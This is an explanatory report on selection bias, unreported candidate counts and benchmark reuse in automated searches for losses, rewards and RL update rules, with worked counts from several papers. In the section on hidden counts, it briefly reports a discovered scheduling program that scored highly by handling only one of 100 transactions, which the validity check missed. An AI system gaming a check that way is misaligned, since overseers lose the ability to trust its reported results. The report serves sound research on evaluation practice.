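# Benchmark Reuse and Unreported Candidate Counts in the Automated Discovery of Losses and Rewards

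## How a search finds a new loss or reward, and why its best score misleads

Training a machine learning model means adjusting the numbers inside it until some measure of success improves. For most of the field's history, people wrote that measure by hand. Since at least 2018, researchers have also used programs to search for better ones. The program proposes many possible training objectives, trains a model with each, and keeps the one that leads to the best result. A *discovered objective* is a loss function, update rule or reward function that such a search found and no person wrote. Searches try tens to thousands of candidates. Researchers then publish the winner, often with the same score they used to select it, and that score is on average too high.

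### What the search rewrites

A loss function turns a model's output into one number that is larger when the output is worse, and training changes the model in small steps to lower that number. Image classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. Squared error also works and produces a slightly different classifier. Either loss can be written in a line or two of code, and there is no general reason to think these familiar losses are the best ones.

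In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error in an environment, usually a game or a simulated robot. The reward function produces a number after each action, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects a larger total. In a miniature version of the game Breakout, the agent gets +1 for each brick its ball breaks. When rewards are rare, an untrained agent has little to learn from, so designers add intermediate terms, such as points for moving a robot's hand closer to an object. A reward search rewrites those terms. It also needs a fixed outside measure of success, such as whether the robot lifted the object, because a candidate reward scored by its own total could win just by giving more points. An update rule is the wider procedure that turns experience into changes to the model.

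*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traces several lines of work on searching for new losses and rewards. Evolved Policy Gradients (2018) and MetaGenRL (2020) learned the numerical parameters of a loss. AutoML-Zero (2020) assembled whole programs from a fixed library of operations. Eureka (2024) used a language model to write reward programs, and RLDiscover itself uses one to edit the source code of working RL algorithms.

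### One search, step by step

*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) is best known for DiscoPOP, a loss for training chat models, but it begins with a smaller case that shows the whole procedure. The goal was a better loss for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The general loop runs as follows.

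1. The researchers give a language model, here GPT-4, some established losses as code, together with the scores those losses achieved.
2. GPT-4 writes a new loss, also as code.
3. Automatic tests check that the code runs and returns output of the right shape. If it fails, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again.
4. The program trains a model with the new loss. For CIFAR-10 this was a small image network, trained for five passes through the data.
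5. A benchmark measures the trained model, in this case by its accuracy on validation images.
6. The score goes back into GPT-4's prompt, and the loop returns to step 2. At the end the researchers keep the best.

GPT-4 first proposed a version of cross-entropy with slightly softened labels, then tuned the amount of softening, then tried a squared error, and then combined the two ideas, which improved the results further. The three best losses also worked on other networks and in runs of 100 passes. Sakana AI, the company where several of the researchers worked, describes the language model as a mutation operator that acts on code. Older searches used much the same loop but made random edits instead.

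Every objective that the search proposes is a *candidate*, including those that fail the tests in step 3. The *inner loop* is one full training run with one candidate (steps 4 and 5), which the search repeats with different candidates. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, also insist on separating two groups of tasks. Scores on the *selection tasks* determine which candidates survive. *Unseen tasks* are not used to choose, tune or name the winner. For example, a search might develop a loss for image classifiers using feedback from two photograph collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and then test it once by training a classifier on a third, CIFAR-100. Some papers call the two groups meta-train and meta-test tasks.

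This is necessary because the search uses the benchmark's test score to decide what to try next. People who know ordinary machine learning can easily miss the problem because the inner loop may look proper, with the model learning from training images and the benchmark measuring it on separate test images. As Goldie and colleagues point out, searching for better scores on the selection tasks still overstates performance, in the same way as a human researcher repeatedly checking validation results.

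Inner loops also take a lot of compute, which limits how carefully researchers can measure each candidate. Li and colleagues estimate that fully evaluating 230 candidates in a single search would take about 1,330 GPU-hours. They therefore screen candidates with short training runs, starting with one run each, and train only the five best at full length, three times each.

### Four benchmarks that searches use

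A search that trains a model hundreds of times needs benchmarks that run quickly. Four of them come up repeatedly in this report, two for reinforcement learning and two for chat.

MinAtar is a set of five small games modelled on Atari titles: Seaquest, Breakout, Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders. In *MinAtar*, Young and Tian (2019) shrank the screen to a 10 by 10 grid and gave the agent separate layers for objects such as the ball, paddle and bricks, so that it did not have to learn to recognise them before learning to play. They trained their agents for 5 million frames per run, a tenth of the number used in a well-known earlier study on the original Atari games. The time saved let them repeat each experiment 30 times, while Atari researchers rarely managed more than five repetitions.

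*Brax* (Freeman, Frey and colleagues, 2021) presents a robot simulator that runs the physics and the learning algorithm on the same chip. Its four-legged "ant" learned to move well in about ten seconds, compared with nearly half an hour in a conventional setup. Other tasks include a humanoid, a two-legged runner called halfcheetah and a claw that must pick up a ball. Google Research's *Speeding Up Reinforcement Learning with a New Physics Simulation Engine* reports that training costs fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000 for comparable workloads. According to *Craftax* (2024), the Gymnax library later reimplemented MinAtar in JAX, the programming framework on which Brax runs.

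MT-Bench tests chat models with 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and GPT-4 grades the answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. But when the researchers showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict was inconsistent in 35% of cases.

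AlpacaEval uses 805 fixed instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, and the score is the expected share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that answer length strongly affects this score. The baseline model scored 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for detail. Their corrected version, which estimates what the score would be if both answers were equally long, narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

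### Why the highest score is too high

The same candidate gets different scores on different runs because each run starts from its own *training seed*, a number that fixes the run's randomness, including the model's starting values and the order of its experience. The differences are sometimes small, but in one of Li and colleagues' robot tasks, a pick-and-place task, a single evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on three seeds. They report the average, 964.7, as a 141-fold improvement over a baseline of 6.8, although two of the three runs scored below that baseline.

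A search might test 100 candidates that are all exactly as good as the old method. Each has a true score of 70, meaning its average over endlessly many runs, and single-run scores follow a bell curve around 70 with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each candidate is run once, most of the 100 measured scores will lie between 66 and 74. The fitted formula in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the highest of 100 such scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which here is a score of about 75. The best candidate will therefore seem to beat the old method by about 5 points, even though it is no better.

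The best of 100 candidates should be expected to score about 75, even though a single candidate would score that high only about once in 160 tries. The winner's expected excess over the mean grows slowly with the number of candidates: about 0.85 standard deviations for the best of three, 1.5 for the best of ten, and 2.5 for the best of 100. Averaging three seeds per candidate reduces the noise, but the winner's expected score is still 72.9.

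The winner's *selection score* is the score the researchers used to choose it. *Selection bias* is the amount by which that score is expected to exceed the winner's true performance because it was the highest of many. A *confirmation score* is a score they measure after the choice is final, with new randomness or on unseen tasks. In the example, a new run of the winner has an expected score of 70. Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse. The name seems to come from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.

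Real candidates differ in quality. Suppose their true scores also spread around 70 with a standard deviation of 2. The winner's expected selection score then rises to about 77. Half of that gain over 70 is real and half is luck. The search has found a better objective, but the winner's selection score makes the improvement look twice as large as it is.

### Hidden counts and reused benchmarks

Selection bias is fairly easy to allow for when the *candidate count*, the number of candidates that could have become the published result, is known. A reader who sees "75, against a baseline of 70" without a count cannot tell a strong result from the example above. Omitting the count can mislead readers even when scores contain no noise. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three language-model search methods on five optimisation problems, running each method 40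 times. One problem, planning how to copy data between cloud regions cheaply, has a deterministic score. On that problem, EvoX ranked last of the three when each method had one run, and first when each could keep its best of 40. A paper that reported only the best score, without the number of runs, could therefore have ranked EvoX either first or last.

A search that makes more attempts also finds more flaws in the benchmark. On a scheduling problem, the best of 40 runs of another method, AdaEvolve, scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. Its program scheduled only one of 100 transactions and skipped the rest, and the validity check did not detect this. Repeating the measurement would not have exposed the error, because the program would have received the same score.

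*Adaptive reuse* means using a benchmark again after its earlier scores have influenced what the search tests next. Nearly every search of the kind described here does this by design, since step 6 feeds each score back to the proposer. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, a study of agents that repeatedly modify themselves, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain why the usual statistical corrections do not cover adaptive reuse. Those corrections require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, but they assume that each candidate was chosen independently of the data used to evaluate it. That assumption fails once the proposer receives scores from the benchmark, because those scores influence later candidates.

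A second invented example shows the size of the gap. A search has 100 small changes to a loss to try, none of which helps in general. Because of quirks in the selection tasks, each change shifts the benchmark score up or down by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one point, and the shifts add up. The search tests the changes one at a time and combines the fifty or so that raised the score into candidate 101, whose expected score is 40 points above the starting loss. If the search had picked fifty changes blindly, the combined shift would have had a standard deviation of only about 7 points, so even a generous correction for the best of 101 such candidates takes off about 18 points. The remaining 22 points are also false, since the expected gain on unseen tasks is zero. New training seeds do not help, because the quirks belong to the tasks, which have not changed.

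Searches also make real progress by combining whatever scored well. GPT-4 did this on CIFAR-10, and the resulting losses held up on other networks. Nobody can tell from the benchmark score alone whether a combination is a real improvement or only fits the benchmark.

Adaptive reuse also starts before a search produces its first candidate. Lu and colleagues opened their prompt with established losses and their scores, and any team that reads earlier papers on MinAtar or MT-Bench starts with similar knowledge, none of which appears in its own candidate count. AlpacaEval's history suggests how such knowledge can affect a benchmark over time. When Dubois and colleagues removed the advantage of long answers, the models that fell furthest in the rankings were open-source ones whose developers had tuned them on human preferences. Dubois and colleagues regard this as consistent with developers having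 exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. The change in rankings doesn't prove that, but the leaderboard was public, so a developer could learn from it what the judge scored highly without running a search.

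## Counting every candidate the search tried

Correcting for selection bias starts with the number of candidates that competed, which published searches rarely report in a form readers can use. Part of the difficulty is that a search produces many things that are not quite separate candidates, such as programs that crash, copies of earlier programs, the same loss with a different constant, and the same training run measured at a different moment. In most of these cases, an attempt belongs in the count if the researchers could have published it had it scored highest, however badly it actually did.

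### What belongs in the count

The count excludes code that fails its validity checks, because that code never receives a score and cannot be selected. In the CIFAR-10 search of Lu and colleagues, a broken draft and GPT-4's repair of it count as one candidate. Code that runs but trains a useless model does count, because it was scored and could have been selected. Rejecting a winner, such as the scheduler that skipped 99 of its 100 transactions, does not reduce the count, because the runner-up that replaces it is still the best of everything else the search tried.

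Duplicates count only if the search scores them again. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) evolved loss functions by random mutation. Before training an agent with a new loss function, their system ran it on ten random inputs and compared its outputs with those of earlier ones. If the outputs matched, the system reused the old score, so the duplicate had no new chance to score well by luck. Retraining it with a new seed would have added as much chance of a lucky score as testing a new candidate of equal quality. Near-copies that get their own training runs do count, but a correction has to allow for their tendency to score alike.

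When a constant in a loss is chosen based on the score, each value tried counts as a separate candidate. DQNReg, one of two losses that Co-Reyes and colleagues highlighted, adds 0.1 times the agent's estimate of future reward to a standard squared error. The best programs from the same search also added some multiple of this estimate to a squared error, and each multiple the search tried counts as a candidate. A constant that researchers fix in advance for every candidate does not increase the count.

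Checkpoints are saved states of a model partway through training. They give each objective extra chances to look good if researchers measure a run 100 times and keep the highest result. Multiplying candidates by checkpoints would exaggerate the problem, since checkpoints are not new objectives and neighbouring ones from the same run are nearly the same model. It is clearer to report both the number of candidates and the number of measurements from which each candidate's highest score was chosen.

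A restart repeats the whole search with new randomness. If researchers publish only the best result from five restarts, the candidates from all five count. If they publish the winner of every restart, the count for each winner includes only the candidates from its own search. Candidates from an abandoned run also count if somebody stopped it because its scores were poor, since the run could have produced the published result if it had scored well. They don't count if a power cut ended the run before anyone saw a score.

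Whether a pilot run adds to the candidate count depends on its purpose. *EvoRank* (2026), which describes a language-model search for ranking systems, recommends first measuring the noise of the evaluation, then using one hand-built candidate to check that the search space offers effects larger than that noise. Measuring the noise of an existing method adds no candidate, but the hand-built one counts if the researchers would have published it. Researchers should record pilot runs on the selection tasks even when these add nothing to the count, because what they learn can shape the search.

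If researchers change the prompt or the permitted building blocks after seeing scores, they start another search, and the candidates from the earlier one stay in the count. Variation they planned beforehand is part of a single search. For example, in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had their system draw one of four instructions at random for each proposal, including one that asked for an unconventional modification.

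Hand-picking results at the end of a search is easy to overlook because it involves no new training. Co-Reyes and colleagues highlighted two losses that they described as particularly interesting and as performing well on the test environments. The losses came from two searches, each using a different set of three training environments. The count should include every loss they could have highlighted instead, including the other high-scoring programs from those searches. If they also used test scores to choose, the test environments were no longer unseen tasks.

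These rules usually produce several numbers, as the same search illustrates. It evaluated around 20,000 programs in about 72 hours on 300 processors. By the end, about 70% of proposals duplicated earlier programs, and a quick trial on a pole-balancing task eliminated about 40% of the rest. Assuming those rates held throughout, if the 20,000 includes duplicates, the search tried about 6,000 distinct programs and trained 3,600 of them on the full set of tasks. If it excludes duplicates, the search proposed about 67,000 programs and trained 12,000 on the full set.

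The candidate counts vary widely, but the expected gain from luck varies much less. If all the candidates were equally good and each ran once, the best score would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average for 3,600 candidates and about 4.3 for 67,000. Miscounting by a few dozen candidates therefore matters little in a search of this size, but leaving out a whole stage of selection can matter much more.

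### A worked count

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) searched for complete update rules. They banned the standard mechanisms of reinforcement learning to push the search towards unfamiliar ones. A language model created new rules by rewriting one major component of an existing rule or by combining two rules. The researchers kept the rules in separate populations, called islands. A new rule replaced one of an island's weakest members if it scored at least the island's average.

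They used two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and ran two searches with each. Every search lasted ten generations, and in each generation every island produced 24 new update rules. The count is therefore:

- 24 rules × 10 generations = 240 candidates per island in one search
- 240 × 2 searches × 2 language models = 960 candidates per island in all four
- 960 × 25 training runs per candidate = 24,000 training runs per island

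The 25 runs come from training each rule on five environments with five seeds.

Sygkounas and colleagues do not state the number of islands. They refer to several, so the total is probably a multiple of 960, such as 1,920 for two islands or 4,800 for five. Their computing time does not determine the number. A generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, or 120 GPU-hours. If there was one island, that allows 12 GPU-minutes for each of the 600 training runs, but small runs can share a GPU, so more islands are possible.

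The paper also does not report how many sampled rules each island began with or how many proposals ran successfully. Some presumably crashed, since the mutation prompt has a place for runtime errors. The researchers also ran extra searches to test how much weight to give code differences when choosing parents. These reached fitness scores of about 0.50 and 0.56, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for the main GPT-5.2 searches. The curves average over more than one search per setting, so if these searches were as large as the main ones, they add at least another 960 candidates per island. These candidates belong in the count if a better result would have replaced the published one, or if the researchers used the scores to choose the setting for the main searches.

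The researchers then dropped the two Claude searches, which had finished with fitness scores of 0.37 and 0.47, from the rest of the analysis. Disclosing this and giving the scores was better than omitting them, but the Claude candidates still belong in the count, because the results would have included Claude's rule if it had been the best. The researchers kept the best rule from each GPT-5.2 search, named CG-FPD and DF-CWP-CP. A claim about how CG-FPD compares with the other rules in its own search involves 240 candidates per island, but a claim that language models can discover competitive algorithms rests on all four searches and involves at least 960.

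Selecting the best checkpoint in each run adds another maximum. Sygkounas and colleagues measured each agent every 5,000 steps, over runs of 500,000 or one million steps, so each run offered about 100 or 200 measurements. During the search, a run's score was the highest of these. For the final results, they tested the best checkpoint again over 100 episodes, which should remove most of the luck of a few easy episodes. They treated the baselines the same way. The published numbers still describe the best moment of training, which favours an unstable method over a steady one with the same average. The researchers report that their two rules often reached high performance and then failed to keep it.

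After the search, the researchers tuned the winning rules. A language model read each rule and suggested a range for every internal constant. A sweep then drew random settings from those ranges and scored them separately for each environment, and the researchers reported the best performance. They do not state how many settings they tried. If ten settings were equally good, luck alone would be expected to raise the best result by about 1.5 standard deviations.

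Sygkounas and colleagues tuned in this way on all ten environments they reported, including the five they call unseen. They didn't use those five to choose the rules, so good results there are still some evidence that the rules transfer. But because they tuned the constants on them, the five are not unseen in the sense used here. On Swimmer, one of the five, CG-FPD scored 247.5 and the best baseline scored 95.0. Both new rules tied with the baselines on another and fell short of the best baseline on the remaining three. Testing CG-FPD on Swimmer with constants fixed beforehand would show how much of that gain depends on tuning.

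The appendix and the results also list different environments. The appendix describes Hopper, a one-legged robot, but the results contain no score for it. The results include a score for Pusher, which the appendix tables omit. This may be an editing slip, but without a search log, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers ran Hopper and left it out.

### What other searches disclose

Candidates are easier to count in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which searched for robot rewards. It had GPT-4 write 16 reward programs, trained an agent with each one that ran, and gave the best back to GPT-4 with a summary of its training. It did this for five iterations per run, with five runs per task, so GPT-4 proposed 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 rewards for each task. The total across 29 tasks is 11,600, but each task has its own reward function, so 400 is the relevant number for judging any one function.

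The 400 is an upper limit on the number of rewards that received a score, because some programs did not run. Every first batch of 16 contained at least one that ran, but Ma and colleagues do not report the total in the main text. They then trained five new agents with each final reward and averaged the highest of ten checkpoints from each agent. The new training runs remove much of the luck that helped a reward win the search. Choosing the highest checkpoint still leaves some room for luck, although they did the same for the rewards that human experts had written.

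Li, Schultz and colleagues disclose much less about the size of their search, giving neither the number of candidates nor the number of generations. They used AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs with a language model, to rewrite two families of algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. They acknowledge that the results come from a single AlphaEvolve trajectory and that they did not measure how much results would vary across independent searches. They computed scores exactly, so the scores contain no random noise, but candidates can still overfit the four training games.

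The selection that followed is better documented. The researchers removed components from the two winning algorithms, measured the effect on the training games and 14 test games, and used the results to write simpler versions. Their tables list six simplified variants of one algorithm and ten of the other. The simpler version of the first, WOP-CFR, typically had about 24% less remaining error on the test games than the original. The researchers had used scores on those games to help decide which components to keep, so the figure is partly a selection score. The simpler version of the second, PM-PSRO, also did well in a separate check on thousands of randomly generated games, which is stronger evidence.

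| Search | Candidates proposed | Separate searches | Candidates fully scored | Selection after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Reyes and colleagues (losses) | about 20,000 evaluated per search; unclear whether this includes duplicates | ten per setting in the learning curves | 3,600 to 12,000 per search, estimated from the stated rates | two losses highlighted |
| Ma and colleagues (rewards) | 400 per task | five per task, included in the 400 | not stated in the main text | best of ten checkpoints, averaged over five new runs |
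| Sygkounas and colleagues (update rules) | 960 per island; number of islands not stated | four, plus extra searches with other settings | not stated | one language model dropped; best checkpoint; tuning sweep of unstated size |
| Li, Schultz and colleagues (game-solving algorithms) | not stated | one reported trajectory | not stated | simplified by hand after tests of 16 variants |

DiscoRL, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, does not fit these columns. Li, Schultz and colleagues place it among methods that represent the update rule as a neural network. These methods gradually adjust the network's parameters instead of proposing separate programs, so counting every adjustment as a candidate would be meaningless. The useful numbers are how many times the researchers trained the rule from scratch, how many configurations they tried, and how many saved versions they chose between.

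The proposal counts in the table range from hundreds per task to tens of thousands per search, and DiscoPOP's search tried roughly 100. Because the counts vary this much, a reader cannot fill in a missing one by assuming a typical search size.

### Candidates scored on part of the benchmark

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *AdaEva* that short screening trials, like those of Li and colleagues in RLDiscover, can greatly change the candidate count. They studied language-model searches for optimisation programs, such as rules for packing items into bins or planning a short route between cities. A standard search scores each program on every example problem in a pool. One version of AdaEva discards a fixed share of programs at set points. The other adds problems one at a time and, from the fifth onwards, discards a program when a statistical test shows it is worse than its competitors.

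The compute budget alone is not enough to work out how many candidates a search tried. On the route-planning task, scoring ten new programs on the full pool takes 640 evaluations, so the budget of 6,400 covers about 100 programs. The version with statistical tests used about 12.5 problems per program on average, so the same budget would cover roughly 500. Across all their settings, Nguyen and colleagues' two methods examined between 2.5 and 10.1 times as many programs as full evaluation did.

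The count should include the discarded programs, because any of them would have advanced to the next round with lucky early results. Early luck can also raise a finalist's average, because AdaEva saves compute by reusing earlier results, including those that helped the finalist avoid elimination.

The effect of discarding a program early depends on the task. In bin packing, the programs ranked in the same order on every problem, so the 92.8% that AdaEva discarded after the first few problems had effectively received a full trial. The rankings agreed less well across a set of continuous optimisation problems, so AdaEva could discard a good program early. By default, though, it can bring discarded programs back to refill the surviving group.

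A usable count therefore gives the number of candidates at each stage. A hypothetical paper might report that 500 candidates were proposed, 430 ran, 390 were distinct and scored on five problems, 40 were scored on all 64, five were tuned with ten settings each, and one was published. If the paper reported only the 40, readers would not know about most of the candidates that had competed, while the total of 500 alone would not tell them how much evidence supported the final choice.

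### Keeping a search log

Those numbers are difficult to reconstruct after a search has finished, so the program that runs the search should record them as it goes. A *search log* is a record of every candidate with its code, parents, scores, seeds and outcome. It should also contain the prompt version, the tasks used to compute each score and the reason a run stopped, so that readers can tell a run interrupted by a power cut from one stopped because of disappointing results.

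Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) built such a log into *CVEvolve*, which searches for programs that process scientific images. At the end of each round, the language-model agent submits its program to a database, which records the program's location, settings, parents and performance. Separate tables hold the history of rounds, the scores on held-out data and the failed attempts, with their code and error messages. The agent consults the database when deciding what to try next, so the search depends on complete records.

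Even this log can undercount. Each round normally ends with one formal submission, but the agent can test a program, look at the output and revise it several times before then. On a task that involved aligning microscope images, Du and colleagues ran CVEvolve for 20 rounds and two rival systems for 500 and 300 iterations. CVEvolve's best program had the smallest error, but its rounds are not comparable to the other systems' iterations, because one round can contain many trials. To count every trial, the log needs an entry each time the agent sees a score.

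Held-out scores need the same care. CVEvolve keeps the held-out images away from the agent that writes the programs, and a separate agent does the testing after each round. On a task of finding bright spots in X-ray images, the score on the development image kept rising towards a perfect 1, while the held-out score peaked in round 5 and fell sharply after round 9, which revealed overfitting. Du and colleagues chose the program from round 5 because it had the best held-out score, and reported that score, 0.788, against 0.298 for the baseline. The improvement is large, but 0.788 is the highest of a series of results on a single held-out image. Because that score was used to select the program, confirming the result would require another image.

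They also used held-out results to choose the final program in two other tasks, one with two held-out images and the other with five held-out pairs. In the second, they did not choose the program with the lowest held-out error, because they reasoned that so few pairs made the ranking noisy. They chose one that did well on both sets instead. Outsiders can recount choices like these when the log is published. The release accompanying *EvoRank* includes the code, configurations, seeds, logs and discovered programs, and the scripts for auditing them.

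## Tracing earlier use of the same reinforcement learning benchmarks

Even a complete search log leaves out what the researchers already knew about the benchmark. In reinforcement learning they often know a good deal, because they run their searches on the same few games and simulated robots. A reader can trace this knowledge by checking how the researchers used each environment in earlier papers.

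Researchers can use an environment to select candidates, tune on it, or report it as unseen. Tuning here means using the environment's scores to decide something other than which candidates survive, such as a learning rate or which of two designs to use. An environment can have several of these roles in the same paper, and researchers sometimes tune on an environment they report as unseen.

### Which searches used which environments

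Much of this work builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a hand-designed algorithm for training agents that removes the incentive to make an action much more or much less likely in a single update. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) searched for a better way to limit these changes. They represented this part of the algorithm, called the drift function, with a small neural network. In each of 672 rounds, they made 32 variants of the network, trained agents with them, and shifted the network towards the variants whose agents finished with the highest scores. The winning algorithm, LPO, came from a search on one Brax robot, Ant. They then wrote a short formula, DPO, that imitates LPO, and tested both on other Brax robots and on MinAtar.

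*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) began a parallel line of work with LPG, an update rule developed on toy problems and tested on Atari games. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) built on LPG with GROOVE, which automatically picks the grid-world levels used to train the rule. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gave both LPG and LPO information about how much training time had passed, and called the new version of LPO TA-LPO.

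*Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (Goldie, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN, an optimiser found by search. An optimiser is the part of an algorithm that decides how far to change each of the agent's parameters. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of finding such components, including asking a language model for code.

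The table gives the roles the researchers describe. The last two rows are from 2026. One is an example task from DiscoGen, which generates practice problems for automated searches. The other is RLDiscover, which uses Gymnasium robots with the same names as Brax's.

| Search | Selected on | Tuned or compared designs on | Reported as unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, 2020 (LPG) | toy environments | Atari, to compare sets of training environments | Atari |
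| Lu and colleagues, 2022 (LPO) | Ant | MinAtar, for PPO's settings | other Brax robots; MinAtar |
| Jackson and colleagues, 2023 (GROOVE) | grid worlds | MinAtar, to compare ways of choosing levels | Atari |
| Jackson and colleagues, 2024 (TA-LPO) | Space Invaders from MinAtar | none stated; PPO's settings came from earlier code | other MinAtar games; Brax robots |
| Goldie and colleagues, 2024 (OPEN) | four MinAtar games, singly and together; Ant; grid worlds | a shortened Breakout, to compare designs | other grid worlds and mazes; Craftax-Classic |
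| Goldie and colleagues, 2025 (comparison of methods) | Ant, or four MinAtar games together | every test environment, for learning rates | MinAtar after selection on Ant, and the reverse; Humanoid, Hopper, Walker, Cartpole, Craftax-Classic |
| Goldie and colleagues, 2026 (DiscoGen's example task) | Ant, Freeway | none stated | Pusher, Craftax |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 (RLDiscover) | one task per search, including Gymnasium's Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid | none stated | tasks other than the one on which a program evolved |

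Jakob Foerster co-wrote six of these eight papers, so the table mostly shows how knowledge passes among collaborators. Knowledge may pass less easily between groups that do not work together.

A single row can oversimplify the history. Lu and colleagues (2022) call the Brax robots other than Ant unseen because the search for LPO used only Ant. But they also trained drift functions on other environments, and chose the Ant version for readability. LPO-Zero came from a search on several robots at once (five according to the main text, four according to the appendix). When they wrote DPO, they kept two features that had appeared consistently. The other robots are unseen for LPO, whose parameters depend only on scores from Ant, but they may have had some influence on DPO because the researchers had already seen results from searches on other robots.

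### How knowledge passes from one search to the next

Earlier benchmark use can influence a new search most directly through its starting program. For one experiment in their 2025 comparison, Goldie and colleagues trained new networks to imitate the trained OPEN optimiser from 2024, which came from a search on four MinAtar games. Any selection that shaped the original also shaped its copies. In their language-model searches, the prompts began with the code of a hand-designed method, either PPO or a standard optimiser (SGD or Adam).

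In RLDiscover, the choice of starting program affected the HalfCheetah score more than the search did. The search by Li and colleagues raised the score of their own plain implementation from about 5,094 to 9,054. CleanRL, an open-source implementation, scored about 11,002 before any search, and evolving it added less than 1%. The scores don't show whether CleanRL's lead comes from sound engineering that would help on any robot or from choices that suit the benchmark robots in particular.

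Researchers also reuse ideas about what to search over. Jackson and colleagues (2024) kept LPO's eight inputs and added a second copy of each, multiplied by the fraction of training completed. Goldie and colleagues (2024), inspired by these results, gave OPEN the same fraction as an input.

The researchers tested OPEN's design by removing one feature at a time. For each version, they trained 17 optimisers on a shortened Breakout and ran 64 agents with each optimiser. Removing a measure of inactive neurons, for example, lowered the scores drastically. The 2025 comparison reused OPEN's inputs in a search on Ant and counted Breakout among the environments outside the search. Breakout scores had helped to justify those inputs, although the search itself did not use any.

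GROOVE is a milder case. Jackson and colleagues (2023) used MinAtar to compare several ways of choosing training levels, and their preferred measure came first on all four games. Their main test was on 57 Atari games, which include the full-size originals of the MinAtar games. GROOVE beat LPG on 39 of the 57 and lost on 17. The direct overlap can explain only a small part of that result, since more than 50 of the games have no MinAtar version.

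Earlier benchmark use can also influence later work less visibly, through default hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers fix before training, such as the learning rate, which scales each change to the model. Lu and colleagues (2022) tuned PPO's hyperparameters on MinAtar. For TA-LPO, Jackson and colleagues (2024) used settings from PureJaxRL, a code library that they credit to the 2022 paper. OPEN's settings came from the TA-LPO paper where possible, and the settings in the 2025 comparison were based largely on the 2022 and OPEN papers.

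Appendices sometimes show this reuse. For the OPEN experiments, Goldie and colleagues (2024) tried a range of Adam learning rates on each of these environments, with four runs per setting. They chose 0.003 for Asterix, 0.01 for Breakout, 0.001 for Freeway, 0.007 for Space Invaders and 0.0003 for Ant. The 2025 comparison lists the same five learning rates for LPO, and the same values for Adam's two other main settings, which suggests that the researchers carried them over.

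Inherited settings sometimes favour the baseline rather than the discovered objective. Lu and colleagues (2022) tuned the MinAtar settings for PPO, their baseline, and reused them unchanged for LPO and DPO, so any advantage from the tuning went to PPO.

The 2025 comparison has a clearer problem, because optimisers written by the language model received a learning rate tuned separately for each test environment. For SGD, the tuned rates ran from 0.00025 on Cartpole to 1.17 on Space Invaders, nearly a 5,000-fold range, so the right value gave substantial information about each environment. Goldie and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this tuning effectively relies on a small amount of evaluation in the test environments.

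A language model can also use earlier results that are not in its prompt, because its training data may include the papers and their code. Goldie and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may have been trained on a benchmark's tasks or published solutions. This can also happen with chat benchmarks.

In the 2025 comparison, the prompts encouraged GPT o3-mini to refer to earlier literature and suggested that it might be easier to build a valid drift function from *r* − 1 or log *r*, where *r* is an action's new probability divided by its old one. LPO's inputs and DPO's formula use these quantities. The model's winning drift functions on Ant and on MinAtar both use log *r*.

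In the published example conversation, GPT o3-mini's first draft crashed, but its corrected version scored 0.975 on the search's measure of performance, against 0.970 for PPO. The appendix lists the same function as the winner on Ant. In another of the searches, the best optimiser also appeared early and closely resembled Adam, its starting point. Later candidates contributed little to winners like these, which depended a good deal on the starting code and on what the model had already learned.

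This knowledge can be useful beyond a single benchmark. The language model's drift functions scored worse than the neural networks on the selection tasks but best on the other environments. Goldie and colleagues (2025) were not surprised, because the functions were very similar to PPO and could be expected to work on many kinds of tasks.

### How Space Invaders lost its unseen status

An environment's role can also change between papers, as with MinAtar's Space Invaders, and someone who reads only the latest paper will not notice.

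In 2022, Lu and colleagues described the MinAtar games as out of distribution, meaning different from the environments used in the search. This was fair for LPO because the search had used only Ant and, although the researchers had tuned PPO on MinAtar, they did no further tuning for LPO.

In February 2024, Jackson and colleagues searched for TA-LPO on MinAtar's Space Invaders and trained a new LPO on the same game for comparison. They used the Brax robots as unseen tests, in effect reversing the roles that MinAtar and Brax had in 2022. The label "unseen" was accurate for the new search, which used no Brax scores. But TA-LPO inherited its inputs and basic structure from LPO, which Lu and colleagues had developed on Brax.

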